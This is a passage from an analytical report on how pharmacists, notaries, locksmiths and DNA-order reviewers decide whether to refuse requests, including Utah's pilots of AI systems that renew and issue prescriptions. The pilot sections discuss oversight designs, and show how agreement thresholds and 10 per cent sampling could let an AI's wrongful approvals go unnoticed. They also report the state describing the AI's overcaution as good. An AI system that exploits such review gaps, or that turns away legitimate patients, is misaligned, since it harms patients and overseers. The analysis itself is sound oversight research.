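Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes these rules as providing for at least two gatekeepers. They are a clear case of Kraakman's gatekeeper liability. The word "knowingly" protects a pharmacist who was fooled by a patient, but not one who deliberately ignores a questionable prescription. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforces the rule, warns in its manual for pharmacists that anyone who does this may be prosecuted.

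Britain's Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 set a narrower test, which covers whether a prescription is genuine but not its purpose. Before supplying one of the more tightly controlled drugs, a pharmacist must either know the prescriber's signature and have no reason to doubt it, or take reasonable steps to make sure the prescription is genuine. Separate rules for the National Health Service in England allow pharmacists to refuse to supply a drug when doing so would go against their clinical judgement. So the written rules require an American pharmacist to refuse a genuine prescription that she knows has no medical purpose, but only allow an English pharmacist to refuse it. Professional standards narrow this difference.

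Software can do much of the checking that a prescription is genuine. An electronic prescribing system, for example, can confirm which doctor's account sent an order. But deciding whether the order has a proper medical purpose takes knowledge of the patient, and often a conversation.

### How a pharmacist decides

Suppose a pharmacist receives a prescription for a strong opioid for a patient she has never met. She first checks that it has the details the law requires and comes from someone entitled to prescribe the drug. Then she considers whether the drug and dose make sense for a plausible medical purpose. She looks at the patient's history in the pharmacy's own records and in the state's prescription monitoring database, which lists the controlled drugs that pharmacies report dispensing.

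If the pharmacist is still unsure, she rings the prescriber. The surgeon's office may explain that the woman had a complicated operation last week and is staying with her sister while she recovers, in which case the pharmacist fills the prescription. If nobody at the office can account for the prescription, the pharmacist refuses to fill it, records her reasons and may report the matter to the authorities.

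The call serves the same purpose as the teller's question at the bank, with the advantage that the person who answers isn't the one asking for the drug. It is also the slowest step. The office may be closed, or the pharmacist may wait on hold while a queue forms at the counter. So a pharmacy that wants to fill more prescriptions per hour has a reason to discourage these calls, even though they can protect patients by stopping a bad prescription or clearing a good one.

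### What prescription monitoring has achieved

No study described here measures how many improper prescriptions pharmacists stop, so the share they stop is unknown. Researchers have instead studied what happens when prescribers and pharmacists get better information. New York started the first American prescription drug monitoring programme in 1918 and ended it three years later. By 2021 every state had one, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (2025), though the states differ in who may see the data and whether anyone must check it before prescribing or dispensing.

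*Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* summarises the best-designed test, a randomised trial of 754 American patients who had obtained opioids from several prescribers and several pharmacies within three months. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers sent each patient's prescription claims to the prescribers, with a letter about safer prescribing. Over the next year, this group's reductions were greater than the control group's by 24 per cent for the number of prescribers used, 16 per cent for pharmacies and 15 per cent for opioid prescriptions.

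The control group is essential because patients picked for an unusual three months tend to look more ordinary later, even if nobody intervenes. A before-and-after comparison alone would have attributed that change to the letters. But the trial didn't measure overdoses, and it can't show whether the missing prescriptions would have been misused or would have treated pain. Because the trial informed prescribers, it is only indirect evidence about pharmacists.

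Studies that compare whole states get closer to measuring harm but are easier to misread. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* reports the results of one of the first, by Reifler and colleagues, which covered 2003 to 2009. Intentional opioid exposures reported to poison centres rose by 0.2 per cent a quarter in states with a monitoring programme and by 1.91 per cent a quarter in states without one. These rates compound to less than 1 per cent and nearly 8 per cent a year. A second measure, opioid use to get high among people entering drug treatment, also favoured states with a programme, but the difference was not statistically significant.

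States that set up a monitoring programme may differ from the others in ways that also affect drug misuse. Some may have acted because they had a worse problem, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The national death rate from drug overdoses also rose by 96 per cent between 1999 and 2008 (Li, Brady and colleagues, 2014, *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality*), so deaths could have risen even where a programme saved lives.

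Research on deaths has had mixed results. One possible reason is that some people who can no longer get prescribed opioids turn to street drugs, which are often more dangerous. Another is that programmes vary widely. Pennsylvania started its database in August 2016 but made its use mandatory in certain situations only from January 2017, according to *Trends in Opioid Prescribing Following Pennsylvania Statewide Implementation*. A study that treats optional and compulsory databases as the same could easily miss the effect of compulsory ones.

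The evidence is also thin for such a widespread policy. Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms*, found 22 studies covering 49 programmes, and only two of the studies reported on illicit and problematic use. Monitoring probably reduces the number of places where some patients get opioids, but whether it also reduces deaths is uncertain.

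### When the employer wants the prescription filled

Even with a legal duty to check prescriptions and a good database, a pharmacist needs time to do the checking. In April 2025 the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million to settle allegations that it illegally filled millions of invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs between August 2012 and March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*. Walgreens would owe another $50 million if the company were sold, merged or transferred before 2032, according to WBHM's *Walgreens to pay up to $350 million in U.S. opioid settlement*.

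The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that Walgreens pharmacists had ignored signs that prescriptions were invalid. It also alleged that Walgreens pressed them to fill prescriptions quickly without confirming that they were legitimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025). The department further alleged that compliance officials refused to share the company's internal data on prescribers with its pharmacists and stopped pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers.

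No court ruled on these allegations, and the government moved to dismiss its complaint as part of the settlement. If they are accurate, Walgreens still had licensed pharmacists in a position to stop a doubtful prescription, but they lacked the time to call the prescriber and the information that would have prompted a call.

Corresponding responsibility is supposed to prevent this by making pharmacists afraid to fill improper prescriptions. But the employer, not the pharmacist, decides how many staff are on duty, and the employer may gain from every sale. Penalties against the chain are meant to correct that. The $300 million settlement comes to about $28 million for each year covered by the complaint, and it came long after most of the prescriptions were filled. The Justice Department had filed a similar suit against rival chain CVS in December 2024, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walgreens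 to Pay up to $350 Million to Settle DOJ Opioid Lawsuit*.

Software wouldn't feel pressure from a manager or get tired at the end of a shift. But a company that wanted more sales could choose what data the software receives and how doubtful a prescription has to be before the software stops it. An auditor who tests only whether the software can spot bad prescriptions would learn little about either choice, just as an auditor who tests pharmacists in a quiet room would learn little about the pressure they face at work.

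### Patients refused medicine they needed

Pharmacies can also refuse too often. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, published a guideline on opioid prescribing that some doctors, insurers and pharmacies applied as if it set fixed limits. In its 2022 revision, the CDC listed pharmacies' limits on how long a prescription could last among the misuses of its earlier advice. It said these misuses had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal symptoms and suicidal behaviour. A person with cancer who is turned away on a Friday evening may spend the weekend in pain and feel accused of a crime.

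Pharmacists answer that they are legally responsible for what they dispense and often can't see why a doctor prescribed it. Pharmacy Times published its explanation of the rule in response to news that pharmacists had been suspended. A pharmacist could lose her licence for filling the wrong prescription but seldom faces any penalty for turning away an honest patient. The patient bears the harm, as a bank's customer does when the bank wrongly delays a payment.

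The CDC says its recommendations should support a clinician's judgement about a particular patient, not replace it. The federal rule similarly depends on the purpose of a prescription and sets no maximum dose. This is fairer to patients than a fixed limit, but it gives a nervous pharmacist less protection because she can't show that she stayed within a limit.

NarxCare, a commercial product used with many states' monitoring databases, turns a patient's prescription history into risk scores, including one for overdose. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in *Wired* a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, whose hospital stopped giving her opioids and whose doctor then dropped her as a patient. The woman worked out that drugs prescribed for her dogs had gone into the database under her name and raised her score. Her case involved doctors, but a pharmacist who saw the score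 could have made the same mistake.

If the doctors had asked her about the score, her answer could have cleared up the error. A pharmacy can find out how often its suspicions are wrong by recording the outcome of each call to a prescriber. If the prescriber gives a good explanation in nine calls out of ten, the calls may still be worth making, but a system that refused all ten patients without calling would do a great deal of harm.

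### What machines already do in the pharmacy

Machines do much of the physical work of dispensing, such as counting tablets, filling bottles and attaching labels, sometimes at a central site that serves many pharmacies. The pharmacist still decides whether to fill a prescription, and automation could give her more time for that decision. Her employer could instead use the time saved to have her approve more prescriptions.

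In remote verification, a pharmacist at another site checks images of the prescription and the filled bottle. She can still refuse the prescription or call the prescriber, but she no longer sees the person at the counter. A technician there may notice that something is wrong, so it matters whether the technician can stop the sale while the pharmacist investigates.

These systems change the second check. Other AI systems renew or issue prescriptions, which changes the first check, and Utah has gone furthest in testing them.

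### The Utah refill pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence about whether the rule should change. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of drugs it can renew includes no controlled drugs.

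The pilot went live in January 2026 with 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians were to review the system's output for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after it had gone, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

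Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot on 20 April. Eleven of the board's 14 members supported the recommendation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviewed every refill. This addressed the concern about immediate danger, but not when physicians could safely stop reviewing refills.

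The state has since made it harder to move to the second phase. Previously, 250 prescriptions in total were enough for all the drugs. The revised agreement divides the drugs into groups, and each group needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move. The office must also approve the move. Counting each group separately is sensible because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants.

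About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk as moderate or lower in cases where the system and the reviewing clinicians disagreed. An outside team that tested the system adversarially found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops would prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

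It makes sense to study typical users when assessing the risk of ordinary medical errors. But the power to refuse a prescription exists largely because of the few people who aren't typical, and we can learn little about them from average results. Excluding controlled drugs reduces the harm, since those are the drugs people most often try to obtain for misuse.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, described the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Physicians agreed with it about as often as they agreed with one another. Overcaution does patients little harm if a doctor quickly takes over each case the system declines to handle. The state requires companies to treat escalation as a sign that the system is working, and says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. If that holds in practice, a company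 running the AI has a better incentive to escalate doubtful cases than a pharmacist whose manager is timing her.

### Nolla and the first prescription

A refill relies on a judgement that a clinician has already made. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI makes that first judgement too. Adults in Utah who want acne treatment verify their identity, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can then issue a prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. The system can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, and it can't treat severe acne.

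Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. In the version reported by Becker's Hospital Review, which published Bruce's article, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes much the same stages. The state's account and the company's own, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes, are stricter at the start and looser at the end:

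| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

A physician can refuse a prescription before it reaches a pharmacy only in the first stage. From the second stage on, a physician can still discover a mistake and contact the patient, which may well be soon enough for an acne cream.

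Nolla needs three things to move to the next stage: written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the physicians. The agreement rate is a weak test of whether the AI refuses requests that physicians would refuse. If physicians would decline 3 requests in every 100, a system that approved everyone would still agree with them 97 per cent of the time and meet the threshold. The state partly addresses this by also requiring the system to miss none of its hard stops, the fixed rules that exclude certain patients, such as those who are under 18 or pregnant. Cases that no rule covers would need a separate count of how often physicians wanted to refuse and the AI didn't.

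The monthly sample has a similar limit. Suppose that in one month the system issued five prescriptions that a physician would have refused, and none led to a complaint or side effect. A random 10 per cent sample would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling would probably reveal a persistent fault within a few months, but a rare one could go unnoticed for much longer. Reviewers who have seen the AI get hundreds of cases right may also begin to defer to it.

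The pilot has safeguards that many automation projects lack. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the automated route then pauses while physicians take back control of every prescription. Patients can ask for a physician at any time without paying extra. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm that the system's output causes, which gives the company a financial reason to refuse unsafe requests.

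### The pharmacist who remains

Utah's AI replaces the prescriber's check but not the pharmacist's. In the refill pilots, a pharmacist can escalate any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company. Every company whose system issues prescriptions must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. The state says it designs the refill pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible.

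A pharmacist who phones about an ordinary prescription can usually speak to someone who has dealt with the patient, or to a colleague who can ask that person. When an AI issues prescriptions directly, the physician named on the prescription may not have looked at the case before the pharmacist calls. A fresh look might be more careful than a busy doctor's defence of a prescription already signed. But the pharmacist can no longer assume that another professional has considered the request, and if she still does, the patient may have one fewer human check than she thinks. Counting how often pharmacists query AI-issued prescriptions, and how often the physician then changes or cancels them, would show how much the remaining check catches.

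Federal law could still limit these pilots. Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules. She also asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe these treatments.

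For controlled drugs, the federal rule is a further obstacle, because it requires an "individual practitioner" to issue the prescription, and the prescription's validity depends on that person's purpose. None of Utah's prescribing pilots has included a controlled drug, so pharmacists there have not yet had to exercise their corresponding responsibility with an AI prescriber. Few people have a reason to deceive anyone to get acne cream, so even a perfect year for Nolla would be poor evidence of how its system would handle requests for opioids.

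## Notaries and locksmiths: checking a person's right to a property

Notaries and locksmiths have to find out whether a customer has any right to the property involved. A notary has to check this when someone signs away a house, and a locksmith when someone wants a front door opened. Both usually meet the person once, for a few minutes, and if they get it wrong, the loss often falls on an owner who isn't there.

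### What a notary checks

In the United States a notary is usually an ordinary citizen, such as a bank clerk or an office manager, whom the state commissions to witness signatures. Deeds, wills and powers of attorney (documents that let one person act for another) often need a notary. According to *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a guide from the National Association of Secretaries of State, the notary ensures that the signature is authentic and that the signer knows what they are signing and signs voluntarily.

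Suppose a woman of 80 comes to a notary to sign a deed that gives her house to the nephew who drove her there. Her passport shows who she is. The notary can check whether she understands the deed by asking her what it does, and stop if she says it is a form for the electricity company. It is harder to judge whether she is willing while the nephew is answering for her, so a careful notary would ask to speak to her alone.

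These checks protect against different frauds. The identity check matters most against seller impersonation, in which someone pretends to own a property and tries to sell it. But sometimes the fraudster deceives the real owner, who would pass any identity check. *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), written for Virginia's legislature, describes homeowners in financial distress who signed away their houses without realising it. It mentions a disbarred lawyer in New York accused of obtaining some 40 properties from such owners.

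### When a notary may refuse

State rules determine how far a notary can act on a doubt. The Florida Department of State's *May I ever refuse to provide notary services?* lists when a notary must, should and may refuse. She must refuse if the signer is absent, if the signer is unknown to her and has no acceptable identification, or if she has a financial interest in the deal. She should refuse if she believes the signer is being coerced or doesn't understand the consequences, or if she suspects the transaction is illegal or deceptive. She may refuse if she isn't comfortable with the request.

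The Hawaii Legislature's statute *Authority to refuse to perform notarial act* (2020) lets a notary refuse if she is not satisfied about the signer's identity or capacity, or that the signature is knowing and voluntary. The National Notary Association (2019) is stricter about refusals, telling notaries that they can't turn someone away because of a gut feeling or a nagging suspicion. Its code of conduct, quoted in National Notary Association (2015), also bars them from refusing a lawful request over "any disagreement with the statements or purpose of a document".

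Limits like these protect signers from prejudice, since a notary who could act on any feeling might turn people away because of their accent. But suspicion often starts as a feeling, and a notary who can't yet say what is wrong needs a way to find out. One or two questions about the document may give her a proper reason to refuse, or reassure her.

Florida's guidance suggests that a notary who suspects coercion should say she isn't comfortable and avoid a debate. This also ends the conversation, whereas the bank manager in Columbus changed her customer's mind by continuing to talk. The manager could also call on a fraud department, while many notaries work alone. Jones and colleagues recommend setting up a searchable record of attempted fraud.

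In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office and usually draws up the deed as well as witnessing it. These civil-law notaries also check whether the deal is legal. German law, for example, requires the notary to establish what the parties want, explain the legal consequences, and refuse to take part if the deal has a recognisably unlawful or dishonest purpose. An American notary who isn't a lawyer isn't trained for this and may not give legal advice. The civil-law check covers far more but costs more, because a lawyer has to work through every deed. Software that could do everything an American notary does would still not do most of a German notary's job.

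### Robo-signing

The American "robo-signing" affair of 2010 showed that a check can fail completely even when a person is assigned to do it. In many states, a lender that wanted to repossess a home had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who had checked the loan records. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of these. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said. He also testified that he didn't sign in front of a notary, but notaries certified the affidavits anyway.

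Staff at DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, signed other people's names. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in November 2012 and admitted that the scheme had produced more than a million documents with forged signatures and false notarisations. Earlier that year, the five largest mortgage servicers had settled with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses, in a deal worth about $25 billion.

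The notaries needed no special skill to notice that the signer wasn't in front of them. But many worked for the companies that wanted the documents, and watching every signature would have slowed the work greatly. The Justice Department later alleged that pharmacists at Walgreens faced similar pressure. A bill introduced in Indiana in January 2026 would forbid notaries to act in a transaction if they are officers or agents of one of the parties, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

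Notaries have also notarised documents for absent signers outside the housing crash. In Colorado, two-thirds of notary misconduct cases involved this practice, according to state figures that Jones and colleagues cite. These figures don't show how often notaries refuse when they should, because a state opens a misconduct case only when something has gone wrong. Measuring that would require seeded tests, in which testers deliberately make improper requests, and there seem to be no published results from any.

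A role record based on the notary's legal duties would have listed three checks for each of those affidavits, but nobody was making any of them. An auditor who used that record as the baseline would conclude that almost any software was worse than the notaries. The opposite mistake is to treat the worst notaries of 2010 as typical and accept software that checks only identity.

### How common title fraud is

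The FBI received 12,368 complaints of real estate fraud in 2025, with losses of $275.1 million, up from about $173 million in 2024. These figures come from *Latest FBI Cybercrime Report Shows Real Estate Fraud Losses Rising* (2026), a press release from the American Land Title Association (ALTA). ALTA represents title insurers, which search ownership records and cover buyers and lenders if the seller turns out not to own the property. The longer trend is less clear, because Jones and colleagues give FBI figures of $350 million for 2021, $397 million for 2022 and $145 million for 2023.

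These totals also cover much more than stolen titles, including rental scams, and leave out anything victims don't report to the FBI. ALTA (2026) reported in November that a Senate spending proposal would direct the FBI to give deed fraud, seller impersonation and similar schemes their own section in its annual report, which may lead to better figures.

Title insurers see seller impersonation more directly. ALTA (2026) surveyed 245 title professionals in spring 2026, and 59 per cent of firms reported at least one attempt in the previous calendar year, up from 28 per cent in its 2024 survey. The share reporting an attempt in the previous month rose from 19 to 45 per cent. One in four of the firms that had seen an attempt had paid a claim. Among those that disclosed their average cost per claim, half put it above $100,000.

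The first survey had 783 responses, more than three times as many as the second, and a firm that has just dealt with an impostor has more reason to answer. The association also has an interest in the result, because worry about title fraud helps sell title insurance. Even so, the rise is large enough that some of it is probably real. The share of sales involving impostors could still be small. Most respondents to the first survey handled up to 75 closings a month, so a firm could report an attempt after seeing one in several hundred sales.

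In many of these cases, no real notary ever saw the impostor. In ALTA's *Critical Issues Study Seller Impersonation Fraud* (2024), 43 per cent of firms that had encountered such fraud said fake notary credentials were at least somewhat common, and 31 per cent said the same of real credentials used without the notary's consent. Training notaries to question signers would not help in these cases, because no real notary was asked to notarize anything. Title agents and others still have a chance to notice the fraud, and 46 per cent of firms said it was at least somewhat common to catch it before the sale closed.

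Several states have responded by giving the people who do these checks more power to refuse. Rhode Island's governor signed laws in June 2026 that let notaries turn away anyone who won't provide enough information to prove their identity, and let towns refuse to record suspicious documents from people who are not trusted submitters. Jones and colleagues report that court clerks in Virginia have had to record any document that appears complete, even one that looks forged. They also found that a notary is often the only person to verify a seller's identity, and that Virginia required no training for the job. A law that took effect there in July 2026 requires notary education and makes notaries keep a record of each paper notarisation for at least five years.

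### Notarising by video

In 2011 Virginia became the first state to let a notary and a signer meet by video, known as remote online notarisation. Typically, software examines the signer's identity document and the signer answers questions based on personal records. The notary then talks to the signer on a live video call. The national standards that the National Association of Secretaries of State adopted in 2018 require more than one means of verifying identity.

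The software helps with only one of the notary's checks. She still has to judge, through a camera, whether the signer understands the deed and is signing willingly. She can ask the 80-year-old woman what the deed does as easily by video as in person, but she may find it harder to tell whether the nephew is in the room.

NASS counts 47 states and the District of Columbia with a law that allows remote notarisation. Other counts are lower, partly because some of these laws aren't yet in force. Motto (2026), in *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*, written for a company that sells the service, counts 42 states with laws in effect as of late 2025 and notes that California's starts in 2030. Definitions of remote notarisation also differ. The National Notary Association's guide *Remote Online Notarization* (2012, since updated) notes that the Alabama and Connecticut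 laws cover only paper documents. A Georgia bill to allow the practice failed in 2026, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026).

The federal SECURE Notarization Act would let every notary in the country work remotely, as the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025) explains. It would also set minimum standards and require states and federal courts to recognise notarisations from other states. The bill was still in committee in both houses on 1 July 2026. Congress passed a narrower bill on recognition in 2010, but President Obama declined to sign it that October because of its possible effect on mortgages. The robo-signing affair was becoming public at the time.

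The executive branch has moved in the same direction as the bill. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026) in March. According to a summary by the National Notary Association, it directs housing agencies to consider standardising their acceptance of remote notarisation.

There is little evidence on impersonation during remote notarisation. In ALTA's 2024 survey, 7 per cent of firms that had encountered seller impersonation said it was at least somewhat common for an impostor to pass the online identity checks, and 26 per cent said the same of impostors deceiving a notary in person. These figures are firms' impressions and don't account for how many notarisations took place online and in person, so they can't show which kind of check stops more impostors.

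Documented harm from synthetic video is smaller still. The FBI linked 115 of the real estate complaints in 2025 to AI, with losses of $2.7 million, according to National Mortgage News' *FBI: Real estate cyberfraud rises with more AI, crypto scams*. That is about 1 per cent of both the complaints and the losses, and it includes uses of AI unrelated to notaries. The true number is probably higher, since a victim who never meets the impostor may not know that the impostor used AI.

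Jones and colleagues mention one case in Hallandale Beach, Florida, in which someone used synthetic video to hide their identity on a notarisation call, but they take it from another publication and don't say how the case ended. They also cite an estimate from Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, that such fakes make up 40 per cent of fraud attempts against video identity checks. The estimate isn't specific to notaries. Members of the Virginia study's advisory group, which included notaries, lenders and title agents, were more positive about the online process and thought its questions made impersonation harder. The study's researchers wanted stronger checks, including software to detect synthetic video.

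Alabama's new law, which took effect in October 2026, requires a notary to stop a remote notarisation if the signer's image appears to be artificially generated, according to the National Notary Association. How well this works depends on how well notaries can recognise such images. If notaries come to rely on detection software, they will still make the refusal, but the software's results will determine when they have grounds for it. The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026) also prohibits remote notarisation of deeds in certain transactions.

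Remote notarisation leaves a better record. At one time Virginia required electronic notaries, but not those working on paper, to keep a journal, and many states also require a recording of the call. An investigator can use the recording to see whether the signer was there and whether the notary asked her anything. The certificates on the robo-signed affidavits only stated that the signer had appeared.

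### Can software notarise a document?

No American state appears to let software perform a notarial act without a person. Remote notarisation laws let the notary and signer be in different places, but the notary still has to see the signer and can still refuse. Germany has let founders set up a limited company by video since August 2022, also with a notary on the call. Other countries could have exceptions, as nobody seems to have surveyed every country's law.

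Utah has come closest, by a different route. The Utah Legislature's *Electronic Records Amendments* (2026), in force since May 2026, lets counties accept "digitally authenticated records" once the State Archives has approved their process. An earlier version called these records an alternative to traditionally notarised documents. The summary of the final law drops that phrase, although the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries still describes the law that way. According to the Utah Association of Special Districts' *Senate Judiciary Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice Committee Report* (2026), the sponsor told senators that the records would have the same legal effect as notarised documents if they met the statute's requirements.

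Software in Utah therefore doesn't become a notary, but a county may be able to accept a document that no notary has seen. The protection this gives depends on the authentication standards. A digital signature can be very good evidence of who signed a deed and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but it doesn't show that the signer understood the deed or wanted to sign it, unless the standards require somebody to ask.

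Other states have dropped the notary from some transactions. Maryland no longer requires a notarised bill of sale for certain used cars. From November 2026, Oklahoma exempts many electronic vehicle records from notarisation, including those from car dealers and lenders. Removing the check may matter little in a car sale, because less money is at stake and a notary who glances at a licence adds little protection. But a comparison of notaries with machines won't cover these changes, because they remove the check without replacing it.

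Two bills from 2026 reflect different views of the notary's job. One in Kansas would require every notary to use a biometric anti-fraud system, which would strengthen the identity check. One in New York would require notaries to ask anyone transferring a home a set series of questions to establish that they understand what they are signing. Neither had become law by July. The New York bill would do more for a deceived owner. An AI system could probably ask the questions too, but it would need the authority to stop the deed if the signer's answers made no sense.

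### What a locksmith can check

A man locked out of his flat at midnight wants a locksmith to let him in within the hour, but his identity card may be inside. The locksmith can call the landlord, ask a neighbour, go in with the man and check his papers, or refuse the job. These checks take time, and the locksmith generally earns his fee only if he opens the door. If he lets in the wrong person, someone else bears most of the loss.

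An identity card shows who the man is and perhaps where he lived when he got it, but not whether his tenancy has ended or whether a court has ordered him to stay away from the person who lives there now. Only a question or a phone call is likely to reveal that.

Roughly a dozen American states license locksmiths, usually after a criminal record check, while in Britain anyone can set up as one. A licence is some evidence of a locksmith's honesty, but it gives him little guidance on how to treat a customer he doubts. Illinois also requires a locksmith who opens a lock to record the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. He must get a signature and keep the form for two years, and the police can ask to see it. California has a similar rule for locksmiths who make keys to homes. These forms may deter some people who don't want to leave their details, and they help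 the police afterwards. They record who asked for the work but don't establish that the person was entitled to have it done.

Trade associations, such as ALOA in the United States and the Master Locksmiths Association in Britain, have codes of conduct. An association can expel a member who breaks its code, but where locksmiths don't need a licence, an expelled member can carry on working.

No published study appears to have measured how often locksmiths refuse jobs or estimated how many burglaries or assaults those refusals prevented. Consumer agencies have warned about locksmiths for years, but mostly about bogus firms that overcharge. The Federal Trade Commission tells customers to expect a legitimate locksmith to confirm that they own the property before starting work, but nobody knows how many locksmiths do this. A cheap first step would be to survey locksmiths about whom they turned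 away last year and why.

### Key kiosks and smart locks

Self-service kiosks in American supermarkets and hardware shops now copy keys without an assistant. For ordinary house keys, this may remove little protection, because assistants have long accepted having the key as enough proof of the right to copy it. But an assistant might notice a customer who seemed nervous or gave an odd explanation, which a kiosk wouldn't do. A kiosk that takes card payments records who paid, which may help to trace someone after a burglary but doesn't prevent it.

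Some high-security locks have a stricter system, in which the manufacturer controls the supply of blank keys and its dealers make copies only for people the owner has authorised. The dealer checks a real entitlement against a list, and software could do that well. It would need a way to handle honest exceptions, such as a widow whose husband was the only person on the list.

A smart lock lets a property owner decide in advance who may come in and give each person a code or a digital key. A cleaner's code might work only on Tuesday mornings, and the lock can record each use. This controls ordinary visits more tightly than a spare key hidden outside, and the owner may never need a locksmith.

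Whoever controls a smart lock's account controls who can enter, and sometimes that person isn't the one with the right to decide. In 2018 the New York Times reported on people using smart home devices to harass partners and former partners. One woman told a domestic violence helpline that the code on her front door changed every day and she didn't know why. The lock accepted only the code set by the account holder and had no way to check whether she lived there. A locksmith at her door could have listened to her explanation, looked at her tenancy agreement and let her in.

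People also lose their phones and forget their passwords, so someone has to decide whether to restore their access. Carmakers already make similar decisions when drivers lock themselves out. An adviser for General Motors' OnStar service can unlock a car remotely after verifying the caller, doing a locksmith's job without seeing the person or the car. If a company gives this work to an AI assistant, the assistant will decide who gets in, and the company will have to decide what the assistant should do when a caller passes the identity check but the story sounds wrong.

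## Reviewers of synthetic DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, into a company's website. The company builds the molecule and ships it to her laboratory. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* lists diagnosing disease, improving crops and making biofuels among the uses of synthetic DNA. These companies, known as providers, also sell synthetic RNA, a related molecule. Specialists call both synthetic nucleic acids.

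A small share of the DNA sequences that people order come from dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how some providers then began to check orders, years before any government asked them to. They look for a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone cause serious harm.

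Providers can't refuse all orders for these sequences, because people developing vaccines and diagnostic tests often need them. Like a locksmith, a reviewer has to judge whether the customer has a good reason for the request. But the reviewer usually has more time than a locksmith on a doorstep, and can ask for documents before the order ships.

### From the order to the parcel

Suppose a scientist at a small vaccine company orders a synthetic copy of a gene from a regulated virus. She is a new customer, so the DNA provider takes her name, employer and contact details and checks them, for example against sanctions lists. Software then compares the sequence she ordered with a database of sequences of concern. Most orders match nothing and go straight into production. Hers matches, so the software flags it and a person reviews it.

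The reviewer now has to decide whether the customer is a real scientist with a legitimate use for this gene. He looks into her company, reads her publications and asks what she plans to do with the gene. He may also write to the company's biosafety officer, who is responsible for seeing that staff handle dangerous biological material safely. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of guidance from 2024 and found that they agree on basic checks for every customer and closer checks for those who order a sequence of concern.

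If the answers are consistent, the provider ships the gene. If nobody can account for the order, the provider refuses it and may report it. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, describe a division of labour in which providers detect suspicious orders, deny them and report them when appropriate, while governments investigate whether a wrongdoer is behind them. The reviewer can therefore refuse an order because he lacks good enough grounds to ship it, without proving that the customer means harm.

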